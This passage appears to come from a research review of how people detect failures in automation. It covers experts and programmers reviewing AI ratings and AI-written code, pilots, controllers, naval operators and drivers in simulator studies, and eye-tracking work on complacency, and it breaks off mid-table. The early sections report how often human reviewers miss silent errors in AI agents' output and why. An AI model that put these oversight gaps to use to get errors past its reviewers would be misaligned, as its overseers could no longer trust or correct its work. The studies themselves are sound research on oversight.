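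*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts caught errors that researchers had substituted for some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors that were two points from the correct rating, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also caught more false positives (51%) than false negatives (40%), a smaller gap than Foroughi and colleagues found but in the same direction.

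Experts did not always act on the errors they caught. After seeing the AI's ratings, they could revise their own, and they did so for 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

Code is easier to score because a program either meets its requirements or doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with an AI coding agent, which edits code on request. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect and passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

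Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Most of the seven people who rated themselves advanced programmers did better than beginners, and the average success rates were 57% for the advanced group and 17% for beginners. More experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

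In 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 when they missed it). Longer checking may well help, but some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the defect.

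Encountering a failure seemed to help briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Halfway through the experiment, participants also saw the results for their first three programs. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

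Better displays do not necessarily make people's checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, which lists and summarizes the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

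Missed errors are harder to count outside controlled experiments. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analysed records of three experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These are not ordinary detection rates, because agents often corrected an error before the person could, and an error that nobody caught would not appear in the records.

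Reviewers also miss most errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The 39% and 44% for AI output are not obviously worse than these results for human work, and they can't by themselves show that trust in AI caused the misses. Showing that would require a comparison group who reviewed the same errors but believed a person had made them.

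### Reviewing finished work and watching a live system

A reviewer has several advantages over someone who watches a live system. The error stays in place, there is usually no ten-second limit, and the reviewer can rerun a test or go back to the requirements, so a brief lapse of attention should do little harm. Reviewers still missed more than half of the planted errors, which suggests that their difficulty was different from that of Mackworth's observers.

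Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each of the 43 failures to fix a silent defect occurred:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the automatic check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

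In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A drifting gauge is obvious to anyone who looks at it, whereas a participant could look at this program for several minutes and still miss the defect. Telling reviewers to pay more attention is therefore unlikely to be enough if they don't know what to test.

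Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work, but an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the system it checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because the judges tended to make the same errors.

Omission errors carry over most clearly from live monitoring to the review of AI output. A passed check works much like an alarm that stays silent, and people accept it as evidence that all is well even after being warned that the check is incomplete. People also improve briefly after a visible failure, much as they do in monitoring, where those who have recently seen a failure remember that another is possible. It is less certain that the vigilance decrement carries over. Participants in the coding experiment did better in the second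 half, but they completed only six tasks, while someone who approves AI output all day works more like a factory inspector.

Errors were also very common in these experiments. A third of the programs had a silent defect, and about a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* were wrong. At that error rate, about 59% of the ratings that experts rejected were wrong. If only 1% of ratings were wrong and experts rejected wrong and correct ratings at the same rates as before, about 4% of the rejected ratings would be wrong. Reviewers who found that nearly all their objections were mistaken would probably object less often, and so miss more of the remaining errors.

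## Simulator studies with pilots, controllers, naval operators and drivers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or other volunteers who had learned the task shortly before the test. Airline pilots might miss far fewer failures, because they spend years learning to check instruments and know how an aircraft normally behaves. But they have also seen autopilots work correctly on thousands of flights, which gives them more reason to stop checking than students have.

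### Pilots and autopilot failures

In 1968 Vreuls and colleagues had pilots monitor an autopilot during final approaches in a simulator. In some approaches the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, which is called a passive failure. In others it made the aircraft drift off course at a quarter of a degree per second. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that the pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures (18%) but only 5 of 216 drifts (2%).

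They also took longer to notice the passive failures. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a passive failure and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 180 feet in 15.7 seconds. A drift is easier to notice because the error keeps growing, while an aircraft whose autopilot has stopped may stay roughly on course until the wind disturbs it.

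Pilots probably missed more than 18% of silent failures. Vreuls and colleagues compared three levels of warning, and pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. If the 216 passive failures were spread evenly over the three levels, and all the misses occurred at the level with the least warning, pilots missed 54% of the failures at that level. The real miss rate for silent failures is likely between 18% and 54%.

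Pilots who noticed a failure did not always respond correctly. Some misjudged which axis had failed, some disconnected the wrong one, and some switched off the whole autopilot.

Later experiments also found that response times depended heavily on how obvious the failure was. In 1997 Beringer and Harris found this even among 24 trained pilots with between 290 and 10,000 hours of flying experience. When a fault rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, every pilot responded within five seconds. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, drifted slowly, the fastest pilot took 12.7 seconds and the slowest took more than four minutes.

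### Watching the autopilot or flying by hand

Parasuraman's volunteers found more gauge malfunctions when they monitored without automation. Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in a 1977 experiment with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility while the autopilot controlled its sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither. The pilots were slower to notice failures in a direction they were controlling by hand, and these were the only failures they missed.

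Kessel and Wickens compared manual control with monitoring in a series of experiments at the University of Illinois. They used a much simpler task, keeping a cursor on a moving target. When the system suddenly began responding differently, people controlling the cursor detected the change sooner and more accurately than people watching automation control it.

Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right. In this view, manual control helps if it provides useful cues about the failure and leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise it just adds work. Landing with no view of the runway takes most of a pilot's attention, while following a target with a cursor takes much less.

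An experiment at Delft University of Technology supports this explanation. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) had 20 pilots, nearly all captains or first officers, fly a simulated Piper Seneca, a small twin-propeller aircraft. In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over a minute. In the other, ice built up and slowly pushed the nose upward, and the aircraft would stall (lose lift) unless the pilot acted. No warning sounded or lit up in either case. Each pilot faced both problems twice, once flying by hand and once with the autopilot on, and was supposed to say aloud when anything seemed wrong.

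| Problem | Flown by | Average time to notice | Slowest pilot | Noticed only at the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 s | 39 s | None |
| Engine failure | Pilot | 20.8 s | 42 s | None |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 s | 95 s | 8 of 20 |
| Icing | Pilot | 69.8 s | 92 s | 2 of 20 |

Every pilot eventually noticed every problem, but pilots monitor for ice to avoid a stall. If we count as misses the pilots who noticed the ice only when the plane stalled, the detection rate for icing was 60% with the autopilot and 90% when flying by hand.

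With 20 pilots, this difference might be due to chance. It would be statistically significant if the two pilots who were late when flying by hand were also late with the autopilot (p = 0.03), but not if they were different people (p = 0.11). The difference in average detection times was just short of significance.

Thirteen pilots spotted the engine failure on a gauge when the autopilot was flying, compared with seven when they were flying by hand. The autopilot probably gave them more time to look at their instruments. No display showed the ice. Pilots flying by hand could feel that they had to keep pushing the nose down, while those using the autopilot had to notice the control column moving by itself as the autopilot made the same correction.

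Thirteen pilots kept their hands on the column while the autopilot was flying through ice. Two of them noticed the problem only when the plane stalled, compared with six of the other seven pilots. On average, the pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds sooner. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful pilots may have been the ones who held the column.

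Flying by hand can also hide a problem. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues think the two pilots who noticed the icing late when flying by hand had been correcting for it without realising. Pilots found it easier to detect a problem than to explain it. All of them correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named icing as a plausible cause of the other problem, and some suspected a jammed control surface or shifting cargo.

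### Do professional pilots check the automation?

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied what pilots do when the automation itself is wrong. They tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The simulated flights gave the pilots opportunities to make both omission and commission errors, the two kinds that students in Skitka's study made with an automated aid.

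Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. After the experiment, the researchers compared pilots by what they reported feeling, and found that those who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Pilots who knew they had checked carefully may have been more willing to call themselves accountable, so this is weak evidence that a stronger sense of responsibility would prevent errors.

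Pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared. One such memory concerned a false engine fire warning. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire. This is a problem for any study that relies on people's memory of what they noticed. The Delft researchers took detection times from what pilots said during the flight, but asked them afterwards what had first alerted them, so the detection times are more trustworthy than the reported cues.

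### Air traffic controllers

With an imperfect alert, the students in Thackray and Touchstone's study found about as many conflicts between aircraft as they did without one. In Metzger and Parasuraman's later simulation, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), experienced controllers did not do as well.

Metzger and Parasuraman simulated Free Flight, a proposal to increase airspace capacity by giving pilots more responsibility for their own routes. Controllers would then spend more time monitoring. In the doctoral thesis *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), Metzger explains that controllers' mental workload had already become the main limit on capacity. An aid that points out possible conflicts was supposed to reduce that workload.

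In one experiment, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid. In another, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Their experience therefore did not prevent the inaccurate aid from making them worse at detecting the conflict. But this result comes from a single conflict, which may have been unusually easy or hard to see.

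Workload is a plausible reason why the students and controllers differed. The students only had to watch 16 aircraft, whereas controllers normally also talk to pilots and hand aircraft over to other controllers. People monitor automation worst when they have competing tasks like these. The students also knew which two kinds of event to look for.

Many realistic studies score how well a controller manages traffic overall but do not count missed failures. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026), 17 professional controllers worked for eight minutes each with advanced automation, without it, and with a malfunctioning version. In the last phase, the conflict-resolution software marked some aircraft as taken care of but did nothing about them.

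This is a realistic silent failure, and a controller who believed the marking could easily overlook the conflict. But the performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's own rating and the controller's time to answer an on-screen question. A controller could catch every failure and still get a poor score for answering slowly. The phases also came in the same order for everyone, so a change in the last phase could reflect fatigue or practice as well as the malfunctions.

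### Naval operators without sleep

Navies use underwater vehicles to scan the sea floor with sonar, and operators search the images for mines and other threats. Software can help by circling anything that looks like a target. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested such an aid on 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in the task.

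The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., shortly after midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. Each person did one of the two daytime sessions without the aid and the other three sessions with it. Every set of images contained five targets of the type that mattered most and five of other types. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

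| | Daytime, no aid | Daytime, with aid | After midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Average time taken | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Rested operators found almost the same share of targets with the aid as without it. They accepted about a quarter of its wrong cues and rejected about a fifth of its correct ones, so trained people made both of the mistakes that students made with decision aids.

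Lack of sleep did not measurably reduce detection either, although the operators' estimated alertness fell far below the level at which the risk of accidents becomes high. But it did make them worse at judging their own answers. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms, and their confidence was a less reliable sign that they were right. Their trust in the aid also fell. In real operations, commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat, so misplaced confidence could lead to poor decisions even if the detection rate does not fall.

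The stable detection rate does not prove that the aid protected tired operators, because nobody worked without the aid at night. Unaided operators' detection rate might have been just as stable. The operators had also practised by then. They finished the last session half an hour sooner than their daytime session with the aid, which could reflect skill, haste or both.

For security reasons, the Navy does not disclose how often the aid missed targets or circled harmless objects, so it is impossible to calculate how often operators found the targets that the aid had missed. That rate is the one comparable to the detection rates in earlier experiments. An overall rate of 79% is consistent with either good or poor detection of those targets.

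### Pilots with an automated weapon system

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) reports a very high detection rate. Twelve pilots, with flying experience ranging from just under 100 hours to 5,500, flew a simulator built into the body of a real aircraft. They followed a path shown on the screen, watched lights and gauges for faults, and matched weapons to ground targets by the targets' shape.

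In one six-minute trial, the computer did everything from finding the targets to firing at them. It handled the first five correctly but chose the wrong weapon for the sixth. Hancock asked each pilot afterwards how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and 11 of the 12 pilots reported the error (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 99%).

The pilots did this while flying by hand, the condition in which Parasuraman's volunteers missed most failures. But Hancock had told them the question would come at the end and reminded them just before the trial, which effectively turned the monitoring into a counting task. The trial was also short, with only six targets to remember.

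The question was meant to keep pilots from ignoring the automated task, and it clearly worked. The result shows that pilots can monitor automation while flying if they have a definite reason to follow everything it does, but it doesn't show how many would do so if they didn't expect to be asked about it.

Pilots followed the flight path more accurately when the computer fired the weapons than when they gave the final command themselves. But they responded more slowly to faulty lights and gauges when the computer fired, taking 3.8 seconds on average compared with 3.3. Checking whether the computer had chosen the right weapon may have taken attention away from the gauges, while pilots who fired the weapon themselves had less to check afterwards.

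### Drivers of partly automated cars

Drivers get much less training than pilots, and nobody supervises them once they have a licence. In a partially automated (level 2) car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over if something goes wrong. At level 3, drivers may do something else until the car asks them to take over.

Greenlee and colleagues found a vigilance decrement in drivers of simulated level 2 cars. In an experiment published in 2018, drivers detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they did detect. A second experiment tested whether the decrement occurred because the work was too demanding or too boring.

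Sixty licensed drivers, averaging about 20 years old, sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself through fog at 60 miles an hour. They passed 15 or 30 intersections a minute, each with a stopped car. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane. The automation couldn't detect those cars, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel for each one. The stopped cars alternated between left and right for half the drivers and appeared on a random side for the other half.

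Detections fell from the first ten minutes to the second, then stayed roughly level. Drivers also did worse when cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side. The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads drivers, because a more demanding task should help people who are only bored. But detections did not fall significantly faster during the more demanding drives. The evidence that demanding conditions make drivers miss more hazards is therefore stronger than the evidence that overload causes the decline over time.

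Part of the decline may have occurred because drivers came to expect fewer dangerous cars, as in the older vigilance experiments. In the four-minute practice, 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with 5.3% in the main drive. False alarms also fell during the drive, which suggests that drivers became more reluctant to press the button.

This task resembles driving but has most of the features that critics of artificial vigilance tasks object to. Each stopped car was visible for a third of a second and vanished before the driver reached it. There were 48 or 96 dangerous cars an hour, and drivers could not steer or brake to avoid them. The decline over 40 minutes is good evidence that road scenery does not prevent a vigilance decrement, but the detection rates are a poor guide to how often drivers miss real hazards.

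Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better ...?*, studied a silent failure that drivers could correct, in which the car's automation stopped working properly and the car began to drift out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 500 feet in the extra 4.8 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

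These times include both noticing the failure and responding to it. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel doesn't have to reach for it, and may also feel the steering change. But reaching for the wheel takes perhaps a second, so most of the difference probably comes from drivers with their hands off the wheel noticing later or taking longer to decide to act. This is consistent with the Delft study, in which pilots noticed icing sooner when they had their hands on the control column.

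Touching the controls helps less when the automation is steering normally toward an obstacle. Victor and colleagues tested this in real cars on a test track, in experiments published in 2018. Drivers followed another car for about 30 minutes while the automation drove reliably. The lead car then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not brake for. Of 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

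Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to them. The drivers who crashed saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act, presumably because they expected the car to deal with it. A system that checks only eyes and hands would have classified these drivers as attentive.

These crashes count as misses under the definition used for detection rates, because the driver did not notice in time that the automation was failing. But they are very different from the misses on Mackworth's clock, because for the first second or two, a car that is about to brake looks the same as a car that isn't. A driver who waits to find out may have no time left to brake, so to avoid these crashes, drivers would have to brake for some obstacles that the car was going to handle.

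### Comparing experts with novices

Few experiments have given experts and novices the same task. In the best direct comparison, by Parasuraman's team, eight experienced pilots detected more failures than nonpilots did, but automation reduced detection by a similar amount in both groups. Flying experience therefore seems to have improved monitoring generally without preventing the decline caused by automation.

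With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in that loss of performance. Pilots and nonpilots may also differ in age, motivation and interest in doing well at a task that resembles flying, so the comparison cannot show that training made the pilots better monitors.

Students and professional pilots also made similar errors in two parallel studies that Mosier and colleagues ran after the 1998 experiment to test whether two people working together would make fewer errors than one. Automation bias persisted in the two-person crews, and so did the false memories of an engine fire. This is more worrying than anything the students did alone, because a second pilot is one of the main safeguards on an airliner. It suggests that two people who trust the same instrument may not provide two independent checks.

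Studies that compare experts with novices may underestimate how much expertise helps, because a task simple enough for novices leaves out much of what experts know. Watching four gauges on the task battery, for example, doesn't require knowing how an engine fails or how ice affects an aircraft. That knowledge may matter a great deal in a realistic simulator, but students who can't fly couldn't serve as a comparison group there.

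Expertise may also matter more for understanding a failure than for noticing it. Nearly all the Delft pilots were experienced, yet most did not identify the ice. Vreuls's pilots sometimes disconnected the wrong part of the autopilot. An experiment that measures only how long a person takes to press a key would not reveal either problem.

### What simulators leave out

Nobody dies in a simulator crash, so participants may monitor less carefully than they would in a real vehicle. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tried to make a simulation feel riskier. Forty drivers used a simulated level 3 car on a highway and could watch online videos while it drove. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove well. In the high-risk drive, there was heavy rain, the car occasionally swerved a little toward the lane marking, and the researchers said that half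 of the driver's payment would depend on how well the drive went. (Everyone received full payment in the end.)

Drivers looked at the videos 42% of the time in the low-risk drive and 27% of the time in the high-risk one. They also took over from the automation more often in the high-risk drive, an average of 3.3 times compared with 1.3. If people respond to danger the same way on real roads, simulators without risk will make drivers look less attentive than they are.

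However, the swerves alone would have given drivers a good reason to watch the road. The researchers changed the swerves, the rain and the money at stake all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much the possible loss of money mattered. Losing part of a payment is also a poor substitute for the risk of injury. Victor's test track was more realistic because the drivers were in moving cars, and more than a quarter of them still crashed.

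Simulators also can't reproduce months of use without a failure. Someone who spends an hour a day in an automated car that fails once every six months has about 180 uneventful hours between failures, while Victor's drivers had half an hour and Hancock's pilots had about five minutes. If trust grows and checking declines over months of use, these experiments will overestimate how many failures people catch.

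Even a noticed failure may not keep people watchful for long. In a further drive in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice. Drivers immediately watched the road more, but by the end of the 15-minute drive, those who had experienced the failures early were watching it no more than they had at the start. Their trust also recovered. One failure may therefore leave a driver no better prepared for another months later.

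Participants also know that they are in an experiment, and usually suspect that something will go wrong. The Delft researchers tried to disguise their purpose by telling the pilots that the study was evaluating the realism of the simulation. But the pilots practised calling out failures beforehand, and then met a problem in six of eight flights, or about one every 13 minutes. Airline pilots don't expect problems that often in ordinary flying, so the 60% detection rate for icing may be higher than it would be there.

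The naval study had a similar problem. According to Smith and colleagues, real operators often search an entire set of sonar images without finding a threat, while every set in the experiment contained ten targets. People who expect to find something are likely to search harder than people who have found nothing for weeks. Hancock also accepts that targets in real operations are much rarer than one a minute, and that the short trials may have masked effects of vigilance.

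Simulator studies can also understate how often people notice failures. Most of the Delft pilots did not fly the simulated aircraft type at work, and the cockpit was unfamiliar. It also had no trim indicator, which pilots said would have helped them notice and diagnose the ice. Some of them would probably have noticed sooner in their own aircraft. The artificial features of an experiment can therefore raise or lower the detection rate, and nobody has measured their effects well enough to convert a simulator result into a rate for real operations.

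## Eye-movement studies of whether monitors were looking

Some researchers have recorded where people look while they monitor, because detection rates don't show whether people who missed a failure were looking at it. Drivers in Victor's study crashed into objects while looking straight at them, but Parasuraman's volunteers, who missed about two-thirds of gauge failures, may hardly have looked at the gauges.

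### Moray and Inagaki's argument

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from detection rates. Calling a person complacent is a claim about their attention, so a researcher needs to know how often that person should have looked. Their standard was an optimal observer, who checks each display as often as is worthwhile given everything else that needs attention. A complacent person checks less often than this. But even an optimal observer misses some failures, because nobody can look at every display at once, so a miss alone doesn't prove complacency. Moray later called people who check too often sceptical.

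Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds, and a person with other duties glances at the gauges for a negligible moment every 30 seconds. The person will see the fault only if it starts in the last 10 seconds before a glance. If it starts at a random time, the chance of this is 10/30, or one in three, however attentive the person is at each glance. More generally, if a fault is visible for D seconds and the glances are T seconds apart, with T at least as long as D, the chance of catching it is

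P = D / T

Glances every 20 seconds would catch half the faults, and glances every 10 seconds would catch them all.

Parasuraman's volunteers also had 10 seconds to respond, and those whose automation had constant reliability detected about 32% of failures. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 31 seconds and never misread them would get the same score, ignoring the time it takes to press a key.

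Whether 31 seconds is too long depends on how much a glance interferes with the joystick task. The automation that was 87.5% reliable missed 12 malfunctions an hour. If each was visible for 10 seconds, an uncorrected fault was on the screen for 120 seconds in every hour, and a glance at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. Glancing was therefore worthwhile only if missing a fault was more than 30 times as bad as looking away from the joystick task for a moment. With one such fault a day, the chance per glance would be 1 in 8,640. An operator who rarely checks very reliable equipment may miss almost every failure and still be making the best use of limited attention, unless failures are so serious that even a tiny chance of finding one justifies a look.

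Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacent" was unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces a passage in which they write that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The person in the example does nothing wrong at any glance. If the 30-second interval is a mistake, the fault may lie with whoever gave that person so many other duties.

Parasuraman's team had a partial answer to this argument, since the variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on its other tasks. But the team's only check of where people looked was to watch video informally, and they saw no systematic difference between the groups.

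### Repeating the reliability experiment with an eye tracker

In 2004, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment as closely as they could while recording where people looked, 30 times a second. Twenty-four people with no experience of the task battery did the same three tasks in four half-hour sessions. The automation was 87.5% reliable for six people and 56.25% reliable for another six. For the other twelve, it alternated between the two levels, starting high for six and low for six. After each session, everyone rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own performance.

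The group with constant high reliability detected fewer failures than any other group. People in the variable-reliability groups still did significantly better in blocks where the automation was 87.5% reliable for everyone being compared, so having fewer failures to find does not fully explain the difference.

The group with constant low reliability did about as well as the variable groups, whereas in the original experiment it had done about as badly as the group with constant high reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original in some detail. The difference may have been in the instructions. Parasuraman's team had told people to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, while the Toronto participants did three equally important tasks. People who aren't told to concentrate on other tasks may check the gauges more when the automation often fails.

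The eye data matched the detection rates. People using automation with constant high reliability left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than any other group, and the other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Across 189 observations, longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.57). These results are the most direct evidence that people missed gauge failures because they weren't looking.

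A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation in detection. Some of the rest is probably chance, and some may come from unevenly timed looks, which an average doesn't show. A person who alternates gaps of 5 and 55 seconds looks every 30 seconds on average but would catch only 25% of ten-second faults, compared with 33% for a person who looks exactly every 30 seconds. People can also notice a jumping pointer in their peripheral vision, or look straight at it without noticing the jump.

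The four groups gave similar trust ratings, although with so few people the test had only about a 30% chance of finding a real difference. Individuals who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often and detected fewer failures. People whose automation had constant high reliability tended to be the least confident in their own monitoring, which is odd if they had stopped checking because they thought all was well. They knew that the automation sometimes failed but had rarely seen it fail, so they may have guessed that they were missing some failures.

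In the group with constant high reliability, the gaps between looks grew over the first three ten-minute blocks and then shrank toward those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which they expected to set in after long exposure to reliable automation.

To judge the gaps against Moray and Inagaki's standard, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a model of an optimal observer in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The earlier example can produce the same result. If glancing is worthwhile at both reliability levels, the best interval is 10 seconds at both, because a monitor would miss faults with longer gaps and catch no more with shorter ones.

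The researchers then applied the model to previously reported data, almost certainly from the Toronto experiment. People whose automation had constant high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. The researchers again considered this inconsistent with complacency.

Their own results seem to suggest the opposite. The people whose automation had constant high reliability looked least often and missed the most failures, and their monitoring was furthest from an optimum that was the same for everyone. Moray and Inagaki's definition doesn't require this shortfall to grow during the experiment. The data do count against the idea that people check less and less the longer they use a reliable machine, but this evidence is thin, because the trend comes from six people and the groups did not differ significantly in how their looking changed over time.

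### Moving the gauges to the center

In the original layout, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the gauges were off to one side, so people might have missed failures simply because the gauges were far from where they were looking. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by putting the gauges in the center. Twelve nonpilots worked for four half-hour sessions over two days. The automation stayed 87.5% reliable for six of them and alternated between the two usual levels for the other six. The researchers switched it off for everyone in the last 20 minutes.

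Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly, while those whose automation varied in reliability did not. Neither accuracy on the other tasks nor speed of response explained the difference. Placing the gauges centrally therefore did not prevent the misses, but the experiment can't show how much it helped, because every participant had central gauges.

The result concerns only detection, so it does not show that these people looked at the gauges and failed to notice the faults. Someone steering a drifting circle has to watch the circle wherever it is on the screen, and may look at central gauges no more often than at gauges on the edge. Position does affect looking in other tasks. In a later eye-tracking experiment, people watched a bank of moving dials, and their looks matched the speed of the dials better when the fastest dials were in the middle than when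 they were at the edges.

### Looking without noticing

People can look directly at something conspicuous and not notice it if their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked right at it.

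The radiologists were searching hard for nodules, which don't look like a gorilla. The experiment is therefore a poor model of gauge monitoring, where people know exactly what a fault looks like, but a better model of failures that nobody has described to the operator in advance.

For gauge failures, the most useful analysis would check, for each miss, whether the person looked at the faulty gauge in the 10 seconds before it reset. If they didn't, they were looking too rarely or were unlucky. If they did, looking more often might not have helped. The average gaps between looks in the Toronto experiment can't distinguish these cases.

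### Mind wandering

A person may also look at a display while thinking about something else. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review the evidence that this contributes to poor monitoring. Studies estimate that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time mind wandering. They do it more during long, easy or monotonous tasks, and they respond less to what is in front of them while doing it. Electrical recordings from the back of the scalp, over the areas that process vision, show stronger alpha waves during these episodes. Researchers associate these waves with the brain suppressing incoming information, which could explain how someone can look at a display without taking it in.

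In the most relevant study in the review, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly an airport approach in a simulator and asked them at set times what they were thinking about. The pilots had more unrelated thoughts when the automation did more of the work and they were not interacting with it. They tended to spend the spare time on these thoughts rather than on planning ahead.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees attention, which then goes to unrelated thoughts. They accept that mind wandering could instead make people complacent, and that the existing data can't settle the question. In an experiment published in 2018, the same three researchers found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If that is right, mind wandering is unlikely to explain why the Toronto group whose automation had constant high reliability looked at the gauges least.

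Mind wandering also fits badly with some of the older results. It should be worst when people have nothing to do but watch, yet Parasuraman's volunteers caught nearly every failure when the gauges were their only task. The students tested by Grier and colleagues found watching demanding and thought more about how well they were doing. But Molloy and Parasuraman's students with the simplest monitoring task missed more than half of the failures, as would be expected if their minds wandered. Mind wandering may therefore matter more as a cause of misses in very dull jobs than in busy ones, where other tasks already compete for attention.

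### Disengagement and reduced vigilance

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for differences in eye movements between people who have temporarily withdrawn from a task and people whose alertness has declined. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes watching an autopilot's altitude, speed, heading and flap settings, which constantly fluctuated by small amounts. Occasionally, one of them changed by a larger amount for three seconds. Volunteers had to press one key if the change was in the same direction as the last large one, which counted as correct autopilot behavior, and another key if it was not.

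The researchers varied the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds. They made short waits much more common, in proportions that kept a change from becoming more likely the longer a person had waited. They assumed that long waits would make people disengage and that people would become less vigilant the longer they did the task. They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing important was happening on the screen.

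The following table uses their fitted coefficients to estimate how much each measure changed between the shortest and longest waits, and between the first and last of ten blocks:

| Measure | Longest wait compared with shortest | Last block compared with first |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | About a quarter of a second slower | No clear change |
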